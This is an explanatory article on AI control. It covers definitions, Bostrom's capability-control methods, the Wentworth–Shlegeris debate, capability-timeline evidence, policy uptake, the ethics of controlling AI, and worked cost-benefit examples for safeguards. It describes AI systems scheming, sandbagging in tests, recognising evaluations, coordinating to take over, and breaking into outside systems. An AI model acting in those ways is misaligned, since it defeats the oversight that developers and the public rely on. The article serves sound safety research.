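# AI control: getting useful work from AI systems that are not trusted while limiting the harm they can do

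## What AI control means

AI control is an approach to AI safety that uses safeguards meant to prevent unacceptable harm even if an AI system has bad aims and works against those safeguards. Alignment, by contrast, means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, so that it does not try to do damage. Control limits the damage a system could do when alignment has failed, or may have failed without anyone noticing.

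Banks treat their staff in a similar way. A cashier can pay out only up to a fixed sum, a large transfer needs a second signature, and the person who enters a payment cannot also approve it. A bank has reason to keep these rules even if it suspects no one, because it cannot be sure which cashiers are honest. The rules hinder an honest cashier little, and they limit the loss if the bank has hired a dishonest one. The bank still checks references, which is the counterpart of alignment. The comparison is imperfect because a bank has a fair idea of what a cashier can do, whereas AI models sometimes have abilities that their developers did not predict.

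The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes control, roughly, as securing good outcomes by influencing the options available to an AI system, and alignment as doing so by influencing which options the system wants to pursue. In the simple model in Carlsmith's essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), a system goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best option within the rules. The appeal of the rogue option depends on its chance of success, how much the system wants the power it would gain, and how much it dislikes the means and the consequences of failing. Alignment tries to change those likes and dislikes, while control takes them as given and tries to make the rogue option less likely to succeed or the permitted option more attractive.

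### Language models, agents and trust

Most of these systems are built on large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text. Engineers set up a network of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. A training procedure alters the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, so the rules the program follows come from training rather than from engineers writing them.

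The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February 2026, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples; a language model mostly practises predicting the next piece of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains a broad range of information but is not specialised for any particular task.

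Fine-tuning then trains the base model further for its intended use. Developers may give it chosen examples to imitate, reward the answers that people prefer, or reward answers that pass a program's check, as in mathematics and coding. Broadly, a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and learns how to respond mostly from fine-tuning, so teaching it to decline a question is a different task from removing its knowledge of the answer.

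A finished model is one component of an AI system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, defines an agent as a system that needs fairly little help from people to plan a task with several steps, complete it with the aid of tools, and act on its surroundings. The tools and the code that connects them to the model are called scaffolding. Control matters more for agents because they can act on their own decisions. A person can choose whether to follow a chatbot's bad financial advice, but an agent with access to the person's bank account may send the money before anyone can review the decision.

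Training sets a model's weights, so a developer cannot read the model's aims from them. Tests of its behaviour provide some evidence, but models now more often distinguish a test from real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. A model is untrusted when nobody has yet established its good behaviour well enough to rely on it, even if the model is in fact well behaved.

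Carlsmith uses a slightly narrower version of the distinction, in which trusted labour is work from a source that one can assume is not scheming against the safety effort. His examples are humans and very weak AI systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. His example of untrusted labour is a second copy of the system under oversight. Including weak models suggests that a source can be trusted because it lacks ability, as well as because it has good character.

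Some researchers doubt that the evidence that a model is aligned will ever be good enough. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can in general guarantee alignment across all conditions of use, and that even very rare failures add up at scale. At one failure per million uses, a hundred million uses would produce about a hundred failures. This is a reason to want a second line of defence, though the paper also finds gaps in guardrails that operate while a system is running.

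### Three uses of the word "control"

Researchers use the word in at least three ways, and a safeguard that counts as control in one usage may not count in another.

The research programme called AI control uses the term in its narrowest sense. Wentworth, in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), opens by quoting the programme's own summary, in which it asks AI companies for safeguards that keep harm within acceptable bounds "even if the AIs are misaligned and intentionally try to subvert" them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not meet this standard, because the refusal depends on the model acting as it was trained to. A safeguard such as withholding a password can meet it if the model has no other way to get in.

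According to Wentworth, a critic of the programme, it has two further restrictions. It deals only with scheming, meaning intentional deception by the AI system, and only with the first AI systems useful enough to transform research or the economy, not the far stronger systems that might follow. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and one of the programme's main proponents, called this a reasonable account of its main limitations but defined its scope a little more broadly. Shlegeris thinks control techniques probably reduce risk from "moderately superintelligent" models too, and that they cover some dangers other than scheming as a special case. For Shlegeris, control also includes getting useful research out of a system that is scheming against its users, as well as preventing a disaster, while getting such research out of a system that is not scheming belongs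 to other fields.

In engineering, "control" has an older meaning that does not assume an adversary. A thermostat controls a room by reading the temperature and switching the heating on or off. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, applies this meaning to AI. It uses "control" to mean monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop, so that it behaves as desired. The cause of unwanted behavior might be a hostile user, an unusual input or a fault.

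The Singapore agenda uses this definition to divide up safety research. Risk assessment estimates how severe and likely a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, designing it accordingly and verifying that it meets the specification. Control starts once the system exists. In 2025, control also included work on helping society absorb the effects of AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from July 2026, moved that work into a fourth area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents of misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

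The boundary between development and control depends on what counts as part of the system. Suppose a company puts a filter in front of a language model to block questions about biological weapons. The filter is an outside control if "the system" means only the language model, but it is part of the design if "the system" includes both. The 2025 Singapore Consensus uses such a filter to show why the two areas overlap.

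The Singapore usage is wider than the narrow usage in that it does not require a misaligned system or any other adversary. The 2026 Singapore Consensus treats systems that may try to undermine their own oversight as one especially hard case among others. But the Singapore usage is tighter about timing. It classes removing dangerous material from training data as development, because that happens before there is a system to monitor. Under the narrow definition, the timing is irrelevant and this removal can count as control. If a model cannot do a harmful thing because it never learned how, and cannot fill that gap, the safeguard holds whatever the model's goals are.

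The third usage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which concerns machines far more capable than people. Danaher (2014), in a summary for the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that Bostrom starts from the principal-agent problem in economics. Someone who hires an agent to find a house cannot see how many houses the agent really visited, and the agent wants the fee more than the right house. Bostrom's "control problem" is the same difficulty with a machine as the agent. It is a broad term, because it has two families of solutions. Motivation selection tries to give the machine suitable goals and corresponds to alignment. Capability control limits what the machine can do, and Bostrom describes four ways of going about it:

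- Boxing restricts the machine's contact with the world, physically or by narrowing the flow of information. At the extreme it would answer typed questions with "yes" or "no" and have no other outlet.
- Incentive methods arrange the surroundings so that cooperation pays.
- Stunting handicaps the machine, for instance with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow supply of data.
- Tripwires shut the project down if the machine tries to break out, gains an unexpected ability, or shows suspicious changes in its internal processing.

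Bostrom illustrated the incentive method with a machine that cares only about receiving secret number sequences, or tokens, which its owners hand over one at a time. Each token delivers 99% of the satisfaction the machine has still to gain. If that remaining satisfaction is R, the next token is worth 0.99R and all later ones together are worth at most 0.01R. Suppose the machine believes that disobedience carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and that this loss would end the supply. Disobedience is then worth at most 0.98R. If obedience keeps the risk below 1%, it is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99R, or 0.9801R, so the machine does slightly better by obeying. Bostrom did not regard the scheme as secure, because the machine might come to distrust the people who hold the tokens, or fear that someone will replace them, and take precautions of its own.

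Stunting, which means limiting a machine's intelligence or its access to information, anticipates much of the present work on what models know. Bostrom doubted that giving a machine only facts about peptide chemistry would keep it ignorant of other subjects, because a strong enough reasoner might infer a good deal about them from narrow data. It is also hard to choose how much to stunt a machine, since too little lets it overcome the limits and too much leaves only ordinary software.

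Readers at the time tended to see capability control as a stopgap. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares it to slowing down AI research, because both help while people look for a better solution but don't solve the problem themselves. The notes also say that a constrained machine might do enough useful work to help bring about a more stable situation. That possibility is now a major part of the case for control in the narrow sense, which concerns weaker systems than Bostrom had in mind.

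### Misuse and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse, the user intentionally instructs the AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the adversary is the system itself, which takes actions that it knows the developer did not intend. More generally, a misaligned system is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind treats honest mistakes, in which the system causes harm without realising it, as a separate category, and expects severe harm from them to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment.

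According to the World Internet Conference, misuse has already done considerable harm, while the conditions that could lead to loss of control over highly autonomous systems are still poorly understood.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, by an amount that depends on the technique and on who has access to the model. In the simplest case, a system that faithfully does what its user wants is more useful to every user, including those with bad intentions.

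A limit on the system's abilities or permissions avoids this conflict because it works the same way whether the harmful idea came from a user or from the system itself. An agent with no access to the payment system cannot move money for a fraudulent customer or for its own purposes. A model that doesn't know how to produce a dangerous pathogen cannot share that knowledge or act on it. Such limits also help when the two dangers combine, as in Google DeepMind's example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights out of the company's computers.

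Many safeguards protect against misuse or misalignment, but not both. Closing an abusive customer's account does nothing about a misaligned system. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can stop many would-be misusers, but it offers little protection if the model itself is the adversary.

### Where to put a limit

Carlsmith argues that the options open to an AI system depend on its capabilities and its environment. In practice, developers can limit what the system may do, what it knows, and which domain it works in.

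Operators can limit an AI system's tools, files, network connections and authority to spend money or change records. They usually follow the principle of least privilege, a security rule that gives a system only the permissions its task needs. Because these limits are outside the model, operators can tighten or relax them without retraining it, but the limits do not carry over when someone runs the model elsewhere. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run the model without such limits, and the developer cannot recall it.

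Limits on knowledge are part of the model itself, so they apply wherever it is used. A developer can keep chosen material out of the training data (data filtering) or change the trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities (unlearning). The bank's equivalent is a cashier who does not know the vault combination. Bostrom's doubt about peptide chemistry applies here, since a capable system may be able to reconstruct what it lacks from what it still knows.

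Domain restriction, or scoping, limits a model or its outputs to the subjects and tasks its use requires. The developer specifies what the job needs and excludes everything else, whereas data filtering and unlearning require the developer to specify what is dangerous. An AI mortgage adviser built this way would answer questions about mortgages but would decline to discuss chemistry, or be unable to. The restriction can act on the model's training or on its outputs, so it shares methods with both of the other kinds of limit.

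Monitoring supplements these limits. It is meant to detect harmful or unexpected behaviour early enough for someone to intervene, and to leave a record for investigators if harm occurs anyway. In Carlsmith's comparison with a prison, monitoring corresponds to the guards and fixed restrictions to the bars.

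## Why some researchers put control first, and why others disagree

AI companies already rely on their systems for serious work, including research on the next generation of AI, and nobody can yet show that those systems have good aims. Researchers who put control first expect that nobody will be able to show this while AI becomes useful enough to transform research. Critics such as Wentworth think most of the danger comes later, or from failures that control would not catch.

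### The case in five premises

The argument for control as a near-term priority runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers may not be able to verify that AI systems are aligned before companies come to depend on them.
2. Developers can test safeguards against what a system is able to do, without knowing its aims.
3. Adequate safeguards for the first very useful systems require no fundamental breakthrough.
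4. Those systems may still be weak enough to contain.
5. Contained systems can do research that helps people align stronger ones.

If all five hold, control deserves a large share of safety research now, even if it will fail against much stronger systems later. Shlegeris has used 20% of all safety research as a rough benchmark. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* sets out the proponents' reasoning, and one of its co-authors later guessed that control should get about 20% of the field's effort and perhaps 30% of the safety work inside AI companies. For a hypothetical company with two safety teams, one much more competent than the other, Redwood Research advised having the better team work on control and the weaker one on preventing scheming, because it thought the quality of the control work would affect the risk more over the next eight years.

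The premise about verification is the least disputed. Developers learn about a model's aims mainly from its behaviour in tests, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls control-undermining behaviour a major challenge to safety testing in practice. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, so the people in charge may not fully understand how that oversight works. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI system good enough to replace AI companies' human researchers in 2027, and they write that the companies are not on track to align it. Better evidence of alignment could still arrive in time, but the argument for control requires only a serious chance that it won't.

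Testing what a system can do is meant to avoid this problem. In the online discussion *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, the idea is that people stay safe even with actively misaligned models because those models cannot subvert them. Testers assume the worst about the system's aims, have a copy of it attempt some harm in a safe setting, and see whether the safeguards stop it. If they do, the result can support a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

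A system that recognises such a test may still hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can counter this by training the copy to perform the harmful task as well as possible, or by asking skilled people to play its part. But they have no comparable way to make a model reveal its aims.

Control and alignment also share many tools. For example, methods for reading a model's internal workings might help show that it means well or catch it attempting something harmful. The Redwood co-author therefore prefers to distinguish between confidence that an AI system couldn't do serious harm without getting caught and confidence that it wouldn't want to do such harm.

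Redwood Research's claim that control needs no breakthrough covers only early systems that are useful enough to be transformative, and only harm from deliberate subversion. The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives the claim some indirect support by finding that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. But existing safeguards don't help if companies leave them out or set them up wrongly. In 2026, several developers reported that models being tested had broken into real outside systems.

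AI systems become harder to contain as they move further ahead of the people and weaker trusted models that check them. The checkers have to recognise harmful actions, and a far more capable system could do damage in ways they don't understand. Redwood Research therefore expects that outside restrictions alone could not keep "wildly superintelligent" AI safe. Carlsmith adds that a developer may need other AI systems to help restrain a very capable one, and if all of them coordinated, they might be able to take over together even though none could do so alone. Carlsmith nonetheless thinks this kind of pessimism has led alignment researchers to neglect the options for controlling systems at or a little above human level, where restrictions have a better chance of working.

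Much of the long-term value of control depends on the remaining premise, which is about research. AI companies share the hope behind it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an automated AI researcher that could also work on safety and alignment. Wentworth thinks the argument fails at this premise.

### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth starts from a simplified future with two stages. In the first, companies build early transformative AI, which is about as capable as people. In the second, they build superintelligence, which is far more capable and, in Wentworth's view, will kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone first solves certain technical problems. Nobody knows how to solve them today. Both the usefulness and the danger of the early systems therefore depend mainly on whether they help find the solutions.

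Wentworth thinks the most typical path to disaster involves no scheming AI. A company builds an early transformative system and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The system returns work that looks good at first glance but is wrong, which Wentworth calls "slop". The company's alignment team has spent its time on present-day models and doesn't know how to judge the answer. It also can't run the decisive experiment, because that would mean building the superintelligence. The team concludes that it has solved the problem, the company lets its systems improve themselves, and nobody finds the mistake until it is too late.

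Control would do little to interrupt this sequence, because the failure is an error that neither the system nor its users recognised. The system would be doing its assigned work, so restrictions on files and network access would have nothing to block, and a monitor looking for sabotage would have none to detect.

One reader replied that people could also test such systems on problems with checkable answers, and suggested that if a system was solving long-standing puzzles in physics and biology, its alignment research would deserve some trust too. Wentworth expects the same system to produce real breakthroughs in those fields and slop in alignment. Training rewards whatever evaluators score highly. A high score usually means a correct answer when answers are easy to check, but when they are hard to check, a model can score better by appealing to evaluators' predictable biases. Another reader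 suggested that the system might often do this by mostly finding clever arguments that the alignment team's favourite ideas will work.

Wentworth argues that adding more stages between early AI and superintelligence does not solve the problem. Each generation would have to align the next one and also get it to do sound alignment work for the one after that, so an unnoticed mistake at any stage could undermine the later ones. Wentworth also does not expect lessons from controlling early systems to carry over to superintelligence, and says that most control researchers don't expect this either.

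Many researchers put the chance of catastrophe at between 2% and 20% because they think an early system is that likely to scheme successfully. Wentworth finds this range sensible for successful scheming but objects that most of the total risk lies elsewhere.

Recent tests fit part of this account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, included tasks that call for judgement in its November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did better where a program can check the answer, as Wentworth would predict. But models are improving at work that calls for judgement. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline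 above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

Wentworth's disaster requires experts to accept bad work, which is the most worrying part of the story. The evaluation task doesn't support that part, because METR's staff could see that the designs were poor. The danger may increase as the work improves, because a nearly correct proposal is harder to reject than an obviously weak one.

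### The replies

Shlegeris did not think the limits Wentworth describes justified giving control less than about a fifth of safety research. An early system that escaped, or sabotaged research on a large scale, could do enormous damage. He thought preventing this would probably reduce risk under a wide range of assumptions, and that anyone who would ignore deliberate subversion by such systems bears some of the burden of proof.

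Shlegeris also pointed out that the agenda includes getting useful research out of a scheming system. Control researchers had mostly studied preventing sudden catastrophes caused by scheming systems because that problem is technically simpler, but they hoped to do more on research quality. This answers Wentworth's objection for systems that deliberately hand over bad alignment work, but not for the case that worries Wentworth most, in which the system isn't scheming and its work is bad anyway. Shlegeris considers that problem worth studying too.

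Another answer is to ask less of the early systems. The Redwood co-author does not think they have to solve the alignment of superintelligence. They could instead help produce successors that, without being superintelligent, are trustworthy and capable enough to take over safety research from people. Those successors would need to be well aligned, competent at open-ended work and wise. The co-author thinks people could make this outcome considerably more likely without entirely new research agendas. A sceptic in the same discussion agreed that this was an easier target but saw many open research questions, especially about when people could safely stop watching the systems.

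Some critics worried that control would speed up dangerous work as well as safety research. They argued that a company that learns to get good research from untrusted models can use them to build superintelligence as readily as to study alignment, and that alignment research may never catch up. Shlegeris replied that this objection counts against almost anything that gives developers more options, but added that it might still be right. Shlegeris also said that control was never a complete plan. Redwood Research had urged companies not to build wildly superintelligent AI while weaker systems could do the critical work, and had suggested that the public ask companies for this too.

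Another concern is that control could hide the problem by preventing the small disasters that might alarm people into acting. One defender of control doubted that it would prevent many such warnings, because a misaligned system would probably avoid obvious damage until it had a plausible chance of success. Control might also produce warnings, since catching a system committing sabotage would give people evidence to examine.

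About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither side of the exchange had really argued the central point. Wentworth expects scheming by early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

### The disagreement in numbers

A reader who liked Wentworth's two stages put some invented numbers into them. Let p be the risk of catastrophe in the first stage and q the risk in the second, for a world that has survived the first. The chance of surviving both is then

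(1 − p) × (1 − q).

The reader set p at 10% and q at 99%, and assumed that a billion dollars spent on either field would roughly double the odds of surviving the stage that field addresses. Spending the money on control would then reduce p from 10% to 5%, while spending it on alignment would reduce q from 99% to 98%.

| Extra spending | First-stage risk | Second-stage risk | Chance of surviving both |
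|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% | 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.0090 |
| $1 billion on control | 5% | 99% | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 |
| $1 billion on alignment | 10% | 98% | 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.0180 |

Alignment spending adds 0.0090 to the chance of survival, 18 times the 0.0005 that control spending adds. Even if control removed the first risk completely, the chance of survival would rise only to 0.0100. On these assumptions, Wentworth is right that alignment should come first.

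The reader nevertheless concluded that control is worth funding, because an extra 0.0005 is a small probability of a very large benefit. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, it amounts to four million lives saved in expectation, at about $250 each. The reader therefore recommended spending billions of dollars on both fields.

The ranking changes with the inputs. Suppose the first-stage risk is 50% and the second-stage risk is 20%, so the overall chance of survival is 50% × 80% = 40%. Doubling the odds of surviving the first stage raises the chance of surviving it from 50% to 67%, and the overall chance to 53%. Doubling the odds for the second stage raises that chance from 80% to 89%, and the overall chance to only 44%. If the same spending would double the odds in either stage, it does more good in the more dangerous one.

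It may not always do so. In the original example, suppose alignment research is so difficult that a billion dollars reduces the second risk only from 99% to 98.95%. The chance of survival is then 0.90 × 0.0105 = 0.00945, slightly less than the 0.0095 from control. A person could agree with Wentworth about where the danger lies and still fund control first, because it is the problem people know how to work on.

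The model also treats the two stages as separate, so it leaves out the main reason for wanting useful work from contained systems, which is that their research could lower the second risk. If control halves the first risk and this research lowers the second to about 98.1%, control would match alignment spending, since 0.95 × 0.019 is about 0.018. Nearly all of that gain would come from the research. If the second risk is near 99%, control can therefore compete with direct alignment work only if contained systems produce alignment research that people can rely on, and Wentworth doubts that they will.

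### Has the near-term window arrived?

The case for control concerns a limited period when AI systems are useful enough to greatly speed up research but still weak enough to contain. By late 2026, there was considerable evidence that they had become useful enough, at least for some kinds of research.

METR measures an AI agent's ability with a "time horizon". It records how long skilled people take on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long the agent can work alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27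 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Everyday work is usually messier than these tasks, which METR designs to be self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic checks for success. METR compares them to work for a new employee or freelancer who knows little about the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from general benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

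OpenAI's figures show that agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both accounts can be true if the agents complete some long tasks but fail many shorter ones. People at the company still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

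A success rate of one half is also low for an assistant, whose work would need a lot of checking, but a misaligned system that could carry out half of its attempts at sabotage would be very dangerous.

AI has already sped up research in at least one company. In October 2026, METR studied Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The result surprised some control researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15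 to 1.3 times that year.

Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

It is harder to tell whether the systems are still weak enough to contain. A time horizon measures performance on assigned tasks, and an agent could defeat a company's safeguards even if it is less useful than one that cannot. A developer would also have to keep repeating its tests as models improve, because a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year.

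Forecasts of how long the period will last differ widely. Lifland and colleagues expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human researchers, working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but finds weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence. Extra research labour has so far sped up progress without running into a shortage of computing power, though one could appear later. Even if progress does not keep accelerating, Davidson expects automation to make it two to three times faster.

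These findings suggest that the window has opened for coding and other research with checkable results. It has opened less for alignment research that depends on judgement, the subject of Wentworth's objection. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the window could close within a few years, and safeguards that companies start designing only after a clear warning might arrive too late.

### Who has taken control up

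In July 2025, the United States government published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommends investing in breakthroughs in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness". Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally, and robustness is the ability to withstand unusual or hostile inputs. According to the Wikipedia article *AI Action Plan*, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the military, is to start a technology programme on these subjects with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation. The plan also calls for the next national strategy for AI research to prioritise them.

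This is not necessarily an endorsement of the argument about misaligned systems. The phrase "control systems" in the Wikipedia article fits the engineering meaning of control at least as well as the narrower one, and a government can want reliable military software without expecting it to scheme.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is closer to control researchers' concerns. The priorities it lists as critical after the past year's developments include evaluations, alignment methods and control methods for AI that resists oversight. It also calls for ways to verify that AI systems supervising other AI systems are trustworthy, and for measures of how far companies have automated their research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all in their individual capacities.

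Contributors could agree on this list without agreeing that control should come first. The document grew out of a conference and several rounds of comments. It records broad consensus, but the contributors were not polled on how they would divide a budget, and it puts alignment and control together in the same priority. The figures of 20% and 30% from the proponents of control remain the judgements of a few people with a strong interest in the subject.

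### Whether control wrongs AI systems

Some people object to control out of concern for the AI systems. A critic in the discussion of Wentworth's essay described a future in which companies use mass surveillance to extract work from large numbers of misaligned systems, and called it a potential "moral horror". The critic might have accepted this to save humanity, but doubted that control would do so.

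The objection holds only if AI systems have interests that matter morally, for example because they can suffer. If they might have such interests, a developer has some reason to be cautious before anyone knows whether they do.

The Redwood co-author sympathised with the concern but saw little wrong with the techniques themselves, unless it is bad to frustrate an AI system's desire to take over. This seems reasonable for many restrictions. A bank does not mistreat a cashier by limiting the size of payments, and denying an AI agent access to the payroll does not obviously deprive it of anything it was owed. The reply is less convincing for constant surveillance, or for work that a system would refuse if it could, because an AI system, unlike a cashier, cannot resign.

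The co-author also wanted developers to learn what AI systems prefer and try to satisfy those preferences. One proposal is to keep the weights of a misaligned model so that people could compensate it later. Another participant favoured paying AI systems for their work, with large rewards once people have solved the main safety problems. The co-author thought that if the systems would not work willingly even for the payment on offer, the situation would already be bad and control would not make it notably worse. In the same reply, the co-author conceded that control weakens the systems' bargaining position. This concession is significant because a party with no bargaining power has to rely on the other side's goodwill for its pay.

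Treating a system as an adversary might also make it less willing to cooperate. A promise of payment can make Carlsmith's permitted option more attractive only if the system believes the promise. If a model has learned from its training data that developers deceive models in tests, it has a reason to doubt their promises. The same distrust could undermine Bostrom's token scheme.

The co-author answered that control can help with such agreements by making sure the AI system keeps its side. Control does nothing to make the developer comply. The participant who favoured payment acknowledged that people still have to work out how to make a commitment to an AI system credible.

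## Judging a safeguard by the harm it prevents and the work it costs

A safeguard changes how much useful work an AI system does and how much harm its operator should expect from it. Expected harm is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $1 million is an expected harm of $10,000. An operator can bring the expected harm to zero by switching the system off, but then gets no work from it. The operator therefore has to weigh the harm each safeguard prevents against the useful work lost by using it.

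### What safeguards cost

Monitoring takes computing power, because other programs must check the monitored model's actions. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI estimated that its stricter monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the share varied substantially between kinds of work. This monitoring covered tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which OpenAI's more capable models used tools. It also covered all tool use by Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have dangerous hacking abilities.

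eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) likens this to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster, which overstates it. Even if a cluster ran nothing but monitored models, every 100 units of model use would need 20 units of monitoring, so monitoring would take 20 units out of 120, or a sixth. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers.

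OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" to its research from stricter security, without giving a total. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* gives a partial measure. In the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments, the computing power allocated to models of its class fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%. Some of the freed capacity therefore went to other work, but the amount can't be calculated from these percentages because they have different bases. Delays can also hold up safety research, which needs the same models. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move.

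Staff time is often the most expensive part of a safeguard. People have to approve actions, investigate alerts and test systems before release. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that most organisations cannot afford to test agents thoroughly, because testing work with many steps costs far more than testing single answers. It also argues that people who review only the finished output miss errors, so they need to supervise agents during the work.

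Safeguards can also make a system refuse legitimate tasks or lose useful abilities. A hospital pharmacist may ask a legitimate question about a poison and get no answer. A model without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses may be less helpful with vaccines. Operators can easily overlook these losses because they don't appear in any budget.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company gives an agent 1,000 tasks worth $100 each. On every task there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent does $5 million of harm. The work is worth $100,000, but the expected harm is

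1,000 × 1/10,000 × $5 million = $500,000.

The company should therefore expect to lose $400,000 by using the agent, even though there is about a 90% chance that nothing will go wrong.

Suppose an organization can cut its agent's network access, which would make 200 of the tasks impossible but divide the chance of harm on each of the others by 20. It can also pay people $30 a task to review the agent's work, which would divide the chance of harm on each task by 10.

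| Safeguard | Value of work | Cost of review | Expected harm | Net gain | Chance of a $5 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $0 | $500,000 | −$400,000 | about 10% |
| No network access | $80,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $60,000 | 0.4% |
| Human review | $100,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Both | $80,000 | $24,000 | $2,000 | $54,000 | 0.04% |

The last row assumes that the effects multiply, so that the two safeguards together divide the chance of harm by 200.

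Cutting network access gives the best result on average. The value of a safeguard depends on which others are already in place. Review on its own costs $30,000 and prevents $450,000 of expected harm, but once the agent is off the network, review costs $24,000 and prevents only another $18,000.

This conclusion also depends on guesses. If cutting network access reduced the chance of harm by a factor of less than 15, adding review would be worthwhile after all. A company would struggle to tell a factor of 15 from a factor of 20, because the harm happens too rarely to measure its frequency that precisely.

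Automated monitoring can be worthwhile even if it is much less effective than a human reviewer. If running the agent costs $5 a task, monitoring at OpenAI's figure of 20% of that cost would add $1 a task, or $800 for the 800 tasks left without network access. The company would recover that $800 if monitoring prevented 4% of the remaining $20,000 of expected harm.

### Reviewing some of the work

A company can also review only part of an agent's work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a problem of minimising cost. Let *a* be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action. A further number, β, represents how strongly errors spread when one unreviewed action builds on another. The expected cost per action is then

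(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa).

If errors don't spread, β is zero and the answer is all or nothing: review everything when *h* is greater than *c*, and nothing when it is smaller. If errors do spread and *h* is smaller than *c*, the best share to leave unreviewed is

(c − h) / (2βh),

or everything, if this comes to more than 1. When the harm per action is 30% of the review cost and β is 1.5, the result is 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions.

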